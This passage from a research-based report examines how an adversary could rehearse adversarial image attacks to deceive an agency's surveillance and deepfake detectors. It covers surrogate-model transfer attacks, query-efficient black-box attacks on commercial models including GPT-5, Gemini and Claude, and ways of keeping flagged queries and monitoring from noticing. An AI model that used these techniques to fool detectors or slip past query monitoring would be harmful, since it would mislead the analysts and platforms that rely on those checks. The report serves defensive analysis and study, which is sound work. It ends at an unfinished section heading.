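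Carlini and Farid pointed out that a forger who can study a detector before acting has the advantage for hours or days, but over months or years the defender can learn the forger's methods and check old material again. An agency that keeps its original files can run each new detector on them. Such rechecking threatens a deception that has to last for years, but it doesn't help an agency that needs to know today whether the launchers are at the airfield.

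### Whether withheld detectors do better

Closed commercial detectors are somewhat better than open ones at catching ordinary fakes. On Chandra and colleagues' collection, the best commercial products correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio recordings and 82% of images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. The best image product almost never labeled a real picture as fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

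Chandra and colleagues concluded that the companies' lead may come mainly from better training data, so secrecy does not seem to be the reason for it. After retraining on part of the collection, the best open detectors reached 75% on video and 86% on audio. The gap with commercial detectors was wider for images, where the best retrained detector reached 69%. But *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) later found that simple open detectors could do nearly as well as the commercial ones on these images.

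Commercial detectors also lead in newer comparisons, though products differ widely. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial detectors, seven general vision-language models and 24 open-source detectors on 100 difficult images. The typical commercial product did best and the typical open-source one worst, although some open-source detectors matched the best vision-language models. Only 21 of the images were real, so small differences mean little. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) found that two commercial tools, BrandWell and Deepfake Detector, were notably weak on real political deepfakes.

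There is much less evidence about whether closed detectors resist rehearsed forgeries. Eddoubi and colleagues tried their altered images on two commercial services that they had not used as surrogates. Sightengine caught 66% of the generated images before the alterations and none afterwards. Hive's rate fell from 60% to 44%. The test used only 50 pairs of images, too few to establish how much better Hive's detector is, but the Sightengine result shows that hiding a detector's parameters may give no protection.

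Neither service is withheld from the public, since anyone with an account can send it pictures. No public experiment measures how well a detector that only an agency can use would perform, but the agency could test this itself, without revealing anything about the detector, by running it on the 216,000 altered images that Eddoubi and colleagues released. They warn that this test can show that a detector is weak but not that it is safe.

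An agency could also use public and private detectors together. Suppose a public one catches 90% of forgeries, a private one catches 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only 3% of untested forgeries would pass both. If a forger has already discarded everything the public detector catches, 30% of the remaining forgeries would pass. The public detector would still catch most untested forgeries, but the agency would depend entirely on the private detector to catch those already screened against the public one.

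## What an attacker can do knowing only the training data

If an agency keeps its image model private, an adversary can't download or query it but may still know roughly what data it was trained on. Researchers have published several labelled collections of overhead images, and general image models are trained largely on pictures and captions from the web. An adversary who can get similar data can train a surrogate model on it and use that surrogate to attack the agency's model.

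The state with the airfield would start by gathering pictures. Two of the detectors in RAND's drone trials learned from public collections of satellite images, xView and Cars Overhead with Context. For radar, the US Air Force Research Laboratory has released MSTAR, which shows ten types of military vehicle. The state would add photographs of its own launchers, train a surrogate on the whole set, and alter its photograph until the surrogate mislabelled it. It would then plant the photograph once and probably never learn the result. (Poisoning, the planting of hidden weaknesses through training data that Khlaaf and colleagues warned about, is a separate threat.)

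Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, studied this kind of attacker, who gets only one attempt because a failure would alert the defender. Their example is a hospital that uses software to judge pain from patients' faces. A patient seeking drugs cannot test the software but could collect pictures of faces, though they would not know which of medicine's many pain scales the hospital used as labels. The researchers point out that companies often publish the type of model they use but rarely their labelled data, so an outsider will usually know less about the data than about the model. Most laboratory tests of transfer, however, give the attacker the exact training set.

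### RAND's five levels of knowledge

Zhang and colleagues, the RAND team, measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They used CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of object such as cars, dogs and ships. They trained a small neural network that labelled 73% of the pictures correctly. They then attacked it with 10,000 pictures that were not in its training data, altered using Goodfellow's single-step method.

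The attacker with full knowledge computed gradients on the network itself. The other four each trained a surrogate. Those who did not know the network's design guessed it wrong, and those without its training data assembled their own.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and design | 63 | 10% |
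| Design only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

The attacker who knew nothing about the target did 85% as much damage as the one who knew everything. Knowing only the training data added two points to the damage and knowing only the design added three, but knowing both added eight. Data and design may be more useful together because a surrogate model that shares both will behave much like the target. Knowing the exact parameters as well added only two more points.

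If these figures are taken at face value, hiding the training data protects a model very little. Zhang and colleagues still advised the Pentagon to prioritize protecting its models' parameters and training data. In a note, they conceded that such details had given "minor attack advantages" in their experiment and said the Pentagon should weigh the drawbacks of secrecy against the benefits.

### Why a small network cannot settle the question

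All five attacks left the network's accuracy close to 10%, which is what it would score by guessing among ten labels, so an attacker who knew more could have done little further damage. The network was also much less accurate than public CIFAR-10 classifiers before the attacks. The team chose a simple design because they had to train many copies.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 was so uniform that even an attacker with separate data ended up with nearly the same model. To check, they blurred the ignorant attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera. This weakened the attack by only two points. But blurring is a mild change compared with the difference between two satellites photographing different countries in different seasons. Gaps of two or three points could also be due to chance.

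The team tried two defences. In the first, an agency splits its training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and keeps the spare models in reserve in case someone steals the one in use. Splitting the data three ways made each model weaker, and an attack by someone who knew nothing cut accuracy to between 10% and 12%, compared with 18% without the split. In the second, the network's owner scrambled the pixels of every picture in a way that would be hard for an attacker to copy. This made attacks much less effective however much the attacker knew, but it cut the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 20%.

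### When the data overlap only in part

RAND's attackers either had the training data or did not, while Richards and colleagues tested the cases in between. They trained pairs of models of the same design, a surrogate and a target, and separately varied how many classes (kinds of object) both models had learned to recognise and how many of the training pictures of those classes the two models shared. They tried five levels of each, ran every combination five times, and measured how much accuracy the target lost.

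One would expect attacks to work better when the models have more in common. The table gives the correlation between each kind of overlap and the attack's success. A positive number means that attacks tended to succeed more when there was more overlap.

| Dataset | Shared classes | Shared pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 kinds of clothing) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.66 | −0.43 |
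| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 kinds, larger pictures) | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On CIFAR-10, attacks tended to work worse when the models had more training pictures in common. On CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures but more classes, the opposite was true. Richards and colleagues had no explanation for the difference. Since RAND used only CIFAR-10, its finding that the training data hardly matter may not hold for other datasets. Sharing training pictures helped the attacker a great deal on both datasets with 100 classes, and software that has to distinguish many kinds of vehicles and buildings may resemble those cases more closely.

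Even where the overall trend was as expected, it was uneven. On Mini-ImageNet, the attack lowered the target's accuracy by 35 points when the models shared half their classes and three-quarters of the pictures, a larger drop than in any neighbouring combination.

Results also varied more from run to run when the models shared few classes, which matters to an attacker with only one attempt. Suppose a state will plant its photograph only if it is fairly sure of at least a 50% chance of success, and its trials succeed 60% of the time on average. If results typically vary by 5 points either way, an unlucky result two such steps below the average is still 50%. If they vary by 20 points, an equally unlucky result is 20%, and a cautious planner would hold back. This gives the agency little reassurance, because it can't predict the attack's success any better than the state can.

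Adversarial training, a standard defence, also did badly in these tests. Richards and colleagues trained both models on adversarial examples, which usually makes a target harder to fool. But targets trained this way were mostly less accurate under attack than ordinary ones, by up to 5.9 points, and the harm grew as the models shared fewer classes. The researchers think the training prepares a model for attacks based on its own classes, and that attacks based on unfamiliar classes look different.

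### The masked attack

An ordinary attack alters an image in whatever way most easily makes the surrogate give a wrong answer. Suppose the state's surrogate recognises both missile launchers and fuel trucks, which look alike. The easiest way to hide a launcher is to alter the picture slightly so that the surrogate labels it "fuel truck". If the agency's model has no such label, that change may have no effect on its answer.

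Richards and colleagues designed an attack that avoids relying on any one class. At each step, their program hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes, works out how to change the picture using the rest, and repeats this with 100 different selections. It then applies the average change. Averaging mostly removes changes that work only when the "fuel truck" class is available.

With this masked attack, the number of shared classes almost stopped mattering on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and success rose steadily with the proportion of shared pictures. An attacker can therefore rehearse the worst case by training two models that share few classes and no pictures, using one to attack the other, and treating the result as the minimum success to expect against the real target.

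Richards and colleagues call this a reliable lower bound, but that holds only if the real target is at least as similar to the surrogate as two parts of one dataset are to each other. They acknowledge that real overlaps are more complicated. An agency's archive might come from other sensors, and its analysts might distinguish launchers from trucks differently. The surrogate and target in these tests also had the same design, which a real attacker would have to guess.

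### Attacks from a handful of images

Some attackers may need far less data than RAND's did. Li and Guo built surrogates from no more than 20 pictures of two kinds of object. An ordinary classifier trained on so few pictures memorises them and makes a poor surrogate. Eight well-known image classifiers still averaged 81.3% accuracy against attacks built with such a classifier.

A network that learns to redraw pictures worked better. It trains on two kinds of picture and has to redraw every picture of one kind as the same chosen example, so that any dog comes out as one particular dog. This requires learning what distinguishes the two kinds. The attacker then alters a photograph until the network redraws it as the wrong example. These attacks cut the average accuracy of the eight classifiers to 31.3%, compared with 36.3% for attacks built on a standard classifier trained on the same 1.2 million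 pictures as the targets.

Li and Guo also attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition service. With surrogates trained on ten photographs of faces each, they cut its accuracy from 100% to 15.4%. A surrogate trained on millions of faces cut it only slightly further, to 14.3%.

However, these attacks could change each pixel value by up to a tenth of the full range. That is about 26/255, more than three times the 8/255 that the ETH Zurich team mostly used on commercial models. When Li and Guo reduced the limit to about 20/255, Clarifai's accuracy was 33.7% under the ten-photograph attack and 21.9% under the attack that used a surrogate trained on millions of faces. The advantage of more data grew from one percentage point to about twelve. This is only one service and two settings, but it suggests that good data matter more when the changes have to be subtle, such as when an analyst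 may look at the picture.

In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for why so little data can be enough. The early layers of an image model detect simple things such as edges and textures, and they turn out much the same whether the model learns from a thousand pictures or a million. The researchers therefore attacked only the early layers of their surrogate. The attacker alters a photograph x′ until φ(x′) is close to φ(g), where φ stands for those layers and g is a picture of something else.

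The target's early layers will still differ a little from the surrogate's. To allow for this, the researchers looked for the x′ that minimises the largest possible distance between

φ(x′ + a) and φ(g + b),

where a and b are any small distortions. The distortions stand in for the unknown differences between the two models, so a change that survives the worst of them is more likely to work on the target.

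The table shows the average accuracy left on seven image classifiers, again with a limit of about 26/255. Each range covers four attack methods.

| Surrogate's training pictures | Part of the surrogate attacked | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 67.0% |
| 1,000 | Whole model | 40.7–50.3% |
| 1,000 | Early layers | 24.8–26.7% |
| 1,000 | Early layers, allowing for distortions | 17.4–18.7% |
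| 1.2 million | Whole model | 9.7–14.3% |

When each attacker uses whichever method works best, one with a single picture per class does nearly 8 points worse than one with all the training data. Sun and colleagues report a gap of only about 3 points, which is true of the most basic method. The attack barely weakened when the 1,000 pictures had no labels, leaving the target model with 18.1% accuracy. A surrogate trained on a different collection of everyday photographs reduced the target's accuracy to only 16.0%.

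An attacker may therefore need very little knowledge of the training data if the change can be fairly visible and only has to make the model wrong. But all these tests used everyday photographs or faces, so they do not show whether a surrogate trained on such pictures would work against a model for satellite or radar images.

### Preparing for a whole family of models

Instead of guessing one target, an attacker can prepare for every model of a certain kind. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, treat this as a contest between two programs. One alters pictures to cause mistakes, and the other is a surrogate that keeps retraining to resist. If g is the altering program, f is any model in the family F, and L is the loss, the attacker looks for

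the g that maximises the minimum, over all f in F, of the average L(f(g(x)), y).

The attacker prepares for whichever model in the family is hardest to fool. Bose and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the contest has a balance point at which neither program can improve. Those conditions hold for simple models that add up weighted features, but not for neural networks of a fixed design. For these simple models, when there are two labels, the best attack is the same kind of push as in the earlier four-feature example, using the weights of the most resistant model. The proof shows that no other attack of the same size would do more damage to that model, but the attack could still fail.

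The method did well in small tests. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255, Bose and colleagues attacked models whose design they knew but which had been trained on a different sample of the pictures. They succeeded 87.0% of the time, compared with 9.1% to 84.0% for four older methods. When the attacker knew the training data but not the design, the targets misclassified 80.2% to 97.5% of the altered pictures. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew neither the design nor the exact training sample, which is probably the position of a state attacking an agency. The method was less effective against a publicly available hardened model, whose error rate rose only from 12.9% to 21.6%.

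### Choosing a surrogate without testing it

An attacker with suitable data still has to decide how to train on them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that when a surrogate learns from pictures unlike the target's, its gradients align less closely with the target's, so less of the attack carries over. In their tests, common techniques for altering training pictures, such as blending two together, consistently made worse surrogates.

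Training on adversarial examples also makes the surrogate's data less like the target's, but it reduces the quirks that stop an attack from transferring. A little of this hardening therefore helped the attacker, but a lot was a hindrance. Two later papers seem to disagree. *Defense That Attacks* reports that hardened surrogates consistently produced more transferable attacks than ordinary ones. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found no clear link between how robust a surrogate was and how well its attacks transferred. But it compared only models that already had defences, so some hardening may help even if more does not.

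*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) suggests using several surrogates and varying how they are trained before varying their design. Removing surrogates of one type, ordinary or hardened, made little difference to attacks on targets of the other type. An attacker who does not know whether the agency has hardened its model would therefore want both types.

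Hardened surrogates can also help an attacker make a model give a particular false label, but this remains difficult. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), a newer method using two hardened surrogates made a model of a different design give the chosen label in 25.7% and 41.6% of cases, up from 13.1% and 23.2% with the older method.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues cite a large study that found no effective way to get a good surrogate except trial and error. An attacker who cannot query the target can test attacks only on surrogates, and the results may be too optimistic. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the usual test, with one ordinary surrogate, can overstate how well an attack method transfers, because a lucky choice of surrogate can also produce a high score.

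### The cases that researchers have neglected

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of attacks on image classifiers, sorts 164 published attacks by what the attacker is assumed to have. Two of its four criteria concern queries and the answers that come back. The other two are the quality and quantity of the attacker's data. Quality is how far the data overlap with the kind of data the target model learned from (not at all, partly or completely), and quantity is whether there are enough data to train a useful model.

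Most attacks that make no queries assume that the attacker's data overlap completely with the target model's training data. Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for someone with plenty of data that overlap only partly, although they call this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. The state with the airfield is in this position, since it can buy thousands of satellite photographs but cannot get the agency's labelled archive. They count ready-made surrogate models separately. An attacker who downloads a trained model benefits from the data it was trained on without holding them.

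*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) sorts attackers by whether they match the target's data source, model design and class balance (how common each class was in training). This gives eight cases, from matching all three to matching none. Class balance could matter for surveillance, where launchers are rare. A state that trains its surrogate on equal numbers of launchers and empty fields may get a model that reports launchers more readily than the agency's. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the scheme to detectors of manipulated faces but keeps the class balance matched, which leaves four cases. It notes that real attackers rarely have data like the defender's.

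### Large pretrained models

An attacker targeting today's large vision-language models usually downloads surrogates instead of training them, as in most of the earlier attacks on GPT, Claude and Gemini. Those closed models probably learned from much of the same web material as the public encoders, but outsiders cannot measure the overlap.

Such attacks have not always worked. *MAA* (2025) tested several on MiniGPT-4 and a version of Llama 3.2 and found only weak effects, which it attributed to differences in design, training data and training method. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites an attack that made Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, describe pictures wrongly 22% of the time. The much higher success rates of 2026 came with better methods, not with knowledge of the targets' training data.

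Some attacks on these models do not depend on training data. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows only the product's name and puts a written message on a sign or poster where the system's camera will see it.

None of these tests varied how much the attacker knew about a large model's training data, probably because doing so would take too much computing. Richards and colleagues needed 50 trained models for each run on CIFAR-100, and each model took about 1.25 hours of computing. They estimated that repeating the study on the full ImageNet collection would take about 40,000 hours, or four and a half years, on a single graphics processor, and published only partial results. Training dozens of copies of a model like GPT or Gemini would take far more computing.

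A detector that only labels objects in satellite images is much smaller, so an agency could run the experiment on its own. Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommended that the Pentagon do similar studies on the models it uses. The agency could train surrogates on public satellite images, on part of its own archive and on the whole archive, use each one to design attacks on its detector, and measure how much keeping the archive private protects the detector.

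## How limits on queries constrain rehearsal

An attacker who can send inputs to a model and see its outputs no longer has to rely on a surrogate. The outputs show directly whether an altered photograph works, and the attacker can use them to improve it. How much a state could gain from this depends on whose model it can query.

| Where the state tests | How many queries it can send | Who can see them | What success would mean |
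|---|---|---|---|
| A downloaded open-weight model | As many as its computers can run | Nobody else | The deception works on that model |
| The public version of a commercial model that the agency also buys | As many as it can pay for and the owner allows | The company running the service | The deception works on the agency's model or a close relative |
| The agency's own system | Normally none | The agency | The deception works |

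The planted photograph is usually the only input the state can get into the agency's system, and the state can judge the result only from the agency's later behaviour. Limits on queries therefore matter mostly for commercial services.

### Searching without gradients

In the earlier example with four features, an attacker who sees the target's score but not its weights can still work out the weights. If raising the first feature by 0.1 lifts the score from 0.3 to 0.4, that feature's weight must be 1. Three more queries reveal the other weights. But a colour photograph 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values, so testing them one at a time would take over 150,000 queries for a single step.

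Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, needed far fewer because they changed all the pixels at once. Their program adds random noise to the photograph, records the score for the false label it wants, and repeats this with different noise. If δ₁ to δₙ are the noise patterns, σ is their strength and F is the score, the estimated gradient is

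[F(x + σδ₁) × δ₁ + … + F(x + σδₙ) × δₙ] / (σ × n).

Patterns that raise the score get more weight in the sum, so the sum points roughly in the direction that raises the score. The program takes a small step in that direction and starts again.

Some services show only the top label and its score. For these, the researchers started with a real picture of the false subject and gradually blended in the original photograph while keeping the false label on top. If the service showed no score, they made many slightly different copies of the image and used the share that kept the false label in place of the score. They tested all three methods on an image classifier, with a limit of about 13/255.

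| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Britain's NCSC advises owners to hide detailed scores, and in this experiment hiding them multiplied the number of queries an attack needed by more than 200. One commercial service at the time charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries, so the typical label-only attack would have cost about $6,500.

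Better methods soon reduced these numbers. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) also uses only labels. It starts from an image that the model gets wrong and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change. It then tries small random changes and estimates a gradient from which ones change the label. The table shows the typical size of the change still needed after a given number of queries, measured on 100 photographs.

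| Queries | To get any wrong label | To get a chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15/255 | 84/255 |
| 5,000 | 4/255 | 56/255 |
| 20,000 | 2/255 | 23/255 |

With a thousand queries, a fairly small change was enough to hide an object. Planting a label required a more visible change, even with 20,000 queries, than most of the attacks on GPT, Claude and Gemini used.

Hiding takes even fewer queries if the attacker can see scores. *Square Attack* (2019) changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps each change that helps. With the same limit as Ilyas and colleagues, it needed an average of 31 to 197 queries on three image classifiers and failed on at most 0.3% of images. These counts are not directly comparable with the 11,550 because it had to produce only a wrong label, not a chosen one.

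### When a surrogate makes the first guess

An attacker with good surrogates needs even fewer queries, because the queries only have to adjust an attack already built on the surrogates. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) built each attack on up to 20 surrogates and gave each surrogate a weight. If the first image failed, their program made two new images, one with a surrogate's weight raised and one with it lowered, and kept whichever did better on the target. The program therefore searched over at most 20 weights instead of 150,528 pixel values. It made targets give a chosen label more than 90% of the time, with an average of about three queries per image.

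Those targets were trained on the same public collection of photographs as the surrogates, an advantage that a state would lack against an agency's own model. Google's commercial image service was a more realistic test. The attack made it mislabel 91% of images with an average of 2.9 queries, though any wrong label counted as a success.

Surrogate models can also help when the attacker sees only labels. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses the surrogates' gradients to choose which changes to try. It describes the success of transfer attacks that make no queries as inconsistent.

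For today's vision-language models, querying the target may add little to what good surrogates can do. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared two ways of identifying which parts of a picture mattered: querying the target model and querying a free open-weight model. In both cases, they computed the changes to the picture on the same surrogates, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Queries to the target per image | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
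|---|---|---|---|
| None (121 to an open model instead) | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| 61 | 90% | 79% | 59% |
| 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 361 | 96% | 87% | 71% |

Querying the target 61 times worked slightly less well than querying the open model 121 times. Querying the target 121 times brought gains of four to six percentage points, but even these could be due to chance in a test on 100 images. An older method that used one surrogate and refined its images with 800 queries to the target succeeded at most 3% of the time.

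Attackers also still needed to make a visible change, even when they could query the target. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, 121 queries to the target gave success rates of 82% on GPT-5, 46% on Gemini and only 5% on Claude.

Price is hardly an obstacle, since 121 queries cost between 15 and 21 cents. But a state might benefit more from a single query once its photograph is finished. If a photograph developed on surrogate models has a 64% chance of fooling the commercial model, one query would show whether it does. If it doesn't, the state could make another. A photograph that passes could still fail against the agency's own version of the model.

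### When being caught costs more than asking

Counting queries makes sense if each one costs the same. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that this is rarely true of systems that look for forbidden material. Someone who uploads an innocent picture to a social network pays almost nothing, but someone whose picture the filter recognises as forbidden may lose the account. They calculate the cost of an attack as

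(all queries × cost of a query) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag),

where a flagged query is one in which the model recognises what the attacker wants to hide. In their tests of existing label-only attacks, between 50% and 84% of queries were flagged. HopSkipJump typically needed 3,591 queries to bring the change down to 8/255, and the model flagged 1,789 of them.

The researchers redesigned an attack called RayS so that more of its queries use images the filter accepts. They tested both versions on a commercial detector of sexual images and estimated how many accounts an attacker would need on a platform that suspends users after seven violations, as Meta's rules specified.

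| Version of the attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Redesigned | 311 | 79 | 12 |

If each query costs a tenth of a cent and each flag costs a dollar, the original attack costs about $172. The redesigned attack sends more queries but costs about $79. Both attacks needed changes of about 32/255, which people can notice.

The consequences of a failed query for the state with the airfield would depend on which system it was querying. A general-purpose commercial model has no rule against pictures of missile launchers, so the state could repeatedly show it failed versions without losing an account for that reason. In the agency's own system, a flag means that the software has found launchers in the photograph. The flag may alert an analyst, who might also discover that someone is tampering with the archive. Even an attack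 that succeeds on its third query would have run this risk twice.

When being flagged is this harmful, the state's best choice is to prepare the photograph elsewhere and send it once. Debenedetti and colleagues call attacks without queries "perfectly stealthy", but note that such attacks have limited success.

### What the owner of a service can notice

The owner of a commercial service can limit how many queries an account sends, check who the customer is, refuse users in some countries and look for suspicious patterns. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, lists four kinds of clue: what the user asks, who the user appears to be, where the request comes from and how the user behaves over time.

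A query attack can leave a distinctive record because it involves sending many nearly identical pictures, which few ordinary customers do. Debenedetti and colleagues cite two research systems that look for attacks by examining series of queries rather than single queries. Other researchers have since defeated such monitoring in experiments.

Monitoring is also poor at catching a small rehearsal. A forger who asks a chatbot to summarise twenty drafts of a memo looks much like someone editing a memo. An account that asks about a few pictures of one airfield could belong to a journalist or a satellite company. The company that runs the model usually has no reason to know that the airfield matters, and an intelligence agency might be reluctant to explain why it does.

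### How well limits have held

The best evidence on how well these limits work comes from distillation, which also requires many queries. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes it as a cheap way to pass skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". Developers often distill their own models, or other developers' models with permission, but the owners of the leading American models say that others are distilling theirs without permission.

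On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling U.S. AI models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They said Moonshot alone had drawn on 18 American models and wanted skills that included interpreting images.

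CNAS gives more detailed figures, taken mainly from the American companies' reports. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. An outside researcher estimated that these exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. Google reported a separate campaign of over 100,000 prompts. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used 121 queries per photograph, so 16 million queries would be enough for more than 130,000 photographs.

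The companies could replace the access they lost, so these limits did not keep them out. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that when a service blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another. CNAS describes a market of "transfer stations", businesses that resell access to American models in places where the models' owners do not offer it. One lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses, so it already budgets for Debenedetti's flags. An intelligence service could presumably buy the same access, and its few hundred queries would be mixed with other customers' requests for code and translations.

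The figures come from parties with an interest in the dispute. The American companies want to protect their products, and CNAS recommends sanctions and other measures against the Chinese companies. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the September accusations, and none of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment.

American companies detected these campaigns and traced several to particular developers. But the campaigns were enormous, and a rehearsal that needs a hundred queries, or one, would be much harder to detect. The public figures include only detected campaigns, so they cannot show how often small ones go undetected.

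### What a distilled copy is worth to a forger

A distilled copy runs on the forger's own computers, so after the initial copying the forger can test as many drafts as they like without anyone watching. The copy should also be a better surrogate for the original than an unrelated model. In the 2020 translation study, attacks built on a copy of Google's system fooled the original more than twice as often as attacks built on an unrelated model.

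The forger may not need to copy a model himself. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot have released open-weight models, and if the accusations are true, some of these were trained partly on outputs from Claude, GPT or Gemini. Anyone who downloads one of those benefits somewhat from those millions of exchanges without querying an American company.

However, the student learns from the teacher's written answers, without access to the teacher's parameters or vision encoder. The two models could therefore describe ordinary photographs in the same words and still respond differently to small changes in pixels. The student also lacks any fine-tuning, instructions or reporting threshold that the agency has added.

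A copy made to build a good product may also reproduce the teacher's mistakes poorly. CNAS says developers use models to filter errors out of their training data. A forger wants the copy to keep those errors, and would have to query the teacher about material such as satellite photographs and forged memos instead of coding and reasoning problems. Debenedetti and colleagues add that copying a security filter this way requires sending it examples of what it forbids, which it will flag.

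It is unclear how much distillation has improved the Chinese models. CNAS says that measuring this properly would require training the same model with and without the copied answers. Distillation's value for rehearsal is even less certain, because none of the reported campaigns tried to find out what fools the model being copied.

The copied answers may also be unreliable. The September advisory suggests that companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. A state rehearsing through a suspected account would have the same problem, and might release a photograph in the false belief that the model had misread it. With a downloaded model, the company cannot alter the answers given to users it suspects.

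### Records that could expose a forgery

A rehearsal on a commercial service may leave a record of the material, the questions and the time. Transfer stations can hide who is asking, but CNAS notes that they cannot hide the prompt, because the model has to process it to answer. Hive, for example, supplies detectors to the Pentagon. If the state checks its airfield photograph on Hive's public service, a company that works with the agency's own government will have the forgery before the agency does.

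If the agency later becomes suspicious of a picture, it could ask the company whether anyone had submitted a similar one before that picture appeared in the archive. A match would be strong evidence of a rehearsal, especially if the company had received several slightly different versions. The agency would also learn which model the state thought the agency was using. A record of a single picture would prove less, since an innocent customer might have found the picture in the archive and asked about it.

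CNAS proposes a system for catching distillers that could also help with such searches. Companies would exchange hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts, so they could recognise the same material without sharing the text. A hash for doctored photographs would have to tolerate small differences, because changing a single pixel completely changes an ordinary hash.

This kind of sharing faces several obstacles. The Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, restricts what companies may disclose about their customers' messages, and CNAS says it is unsettled how the law applies here. The records are also spread across different companies. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share inputs and answers with the model's developer.

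CNAS would also have the NSA help companies identify the people behind suspicious accounts. Letting the agency search customers' photographs would be a separate step that raises much harder privacy questions. No intelligence agency has publicly described catching planted evidence through a company's records.

Finding no match would be only weak evidence that a state had not rehearsed, because a state that fears these records can rehearse on open-weight models instead, which worked almost as well in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests.

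## How an attacker learns whether the deception worked

A state that rehearses only on downloaded models leaves no record with a company. Once it has released its photograph, however, it can judge whether the deception worked only from what the agency does next.

### Why a successful rehearsal proves little

Most research on transfer reports average success rates, such as 60% over a thousand images, but an attacker with one photograph needs to know whether that one will fool the target model. Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that predicting this is practically impossible without the model's parameters, even for an attacker who knows almost everything else about it.

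Katzir and Elovici trained a network to read handwritten digits and used it as the surrogate. They altered each of 1,000 test images in 100 different ways, then tried the results on 100 target networks. The targets had the same design, training method and training data as the surrogate, and differed only in the random starting values of their parameters. On average, an altered image fooled 8% of the targets, and 2% gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. Their explanation is that where training examples are sparse, training barely changes a network's starting values, so the boundaries between labels there depend on chance.

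The averages were higher on small colour photographs, at 36% and 23%, but different alterations of the same photograph often fooled different targets. The researchers then made matching alterations on two surrogates that also differed only in their starting numbers. The outcomes on the targets matched 80% of the time, largely because many alterations fooled no target. Among those that fooled at least one target, the outcomes matched 27% of the time, and 14% when the target had to give a particular wrong label.

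The last test targeted random forests, which combine many decision trees. The altered digits fooled 74% of them on average. But an image's success on the neural networks was only weakly correlated with its success on the forests (0.24), so an attacker who had tested on one type would have learned little about which images would fool the other.

These experiments put the attacker at an unusual disadvantage. Each attack used a single surrogate and altered the input only just enough to change that surrogate's answer, like the smaller push in the earlier four-feature example. Attackers who made larger alterations and used several surrogates have since fooled leading commercial models in an average of 77% of attempts. Katzir and Elovici go too far when they conclude that transfer is "not much of a threat to real-world systems". Their narrower point still holds, because the state cannot tell from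 that average whether its own photograph is among the 23% that fail.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker loses by failing. Katzir and Elovici describe a traveller trying to get past an airport's face recognition, for whom even an 80% chance of success is too low. But an attacker who weighs gains against losses would accept 80% unless the loss from failure was more than four times the gain from success. An attacker who posts a doctored picture from a disposable account loses little if it fails, while one who tampers with a commercial archive could expose access that took years to obtain.

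### Picking the likeliest photograph

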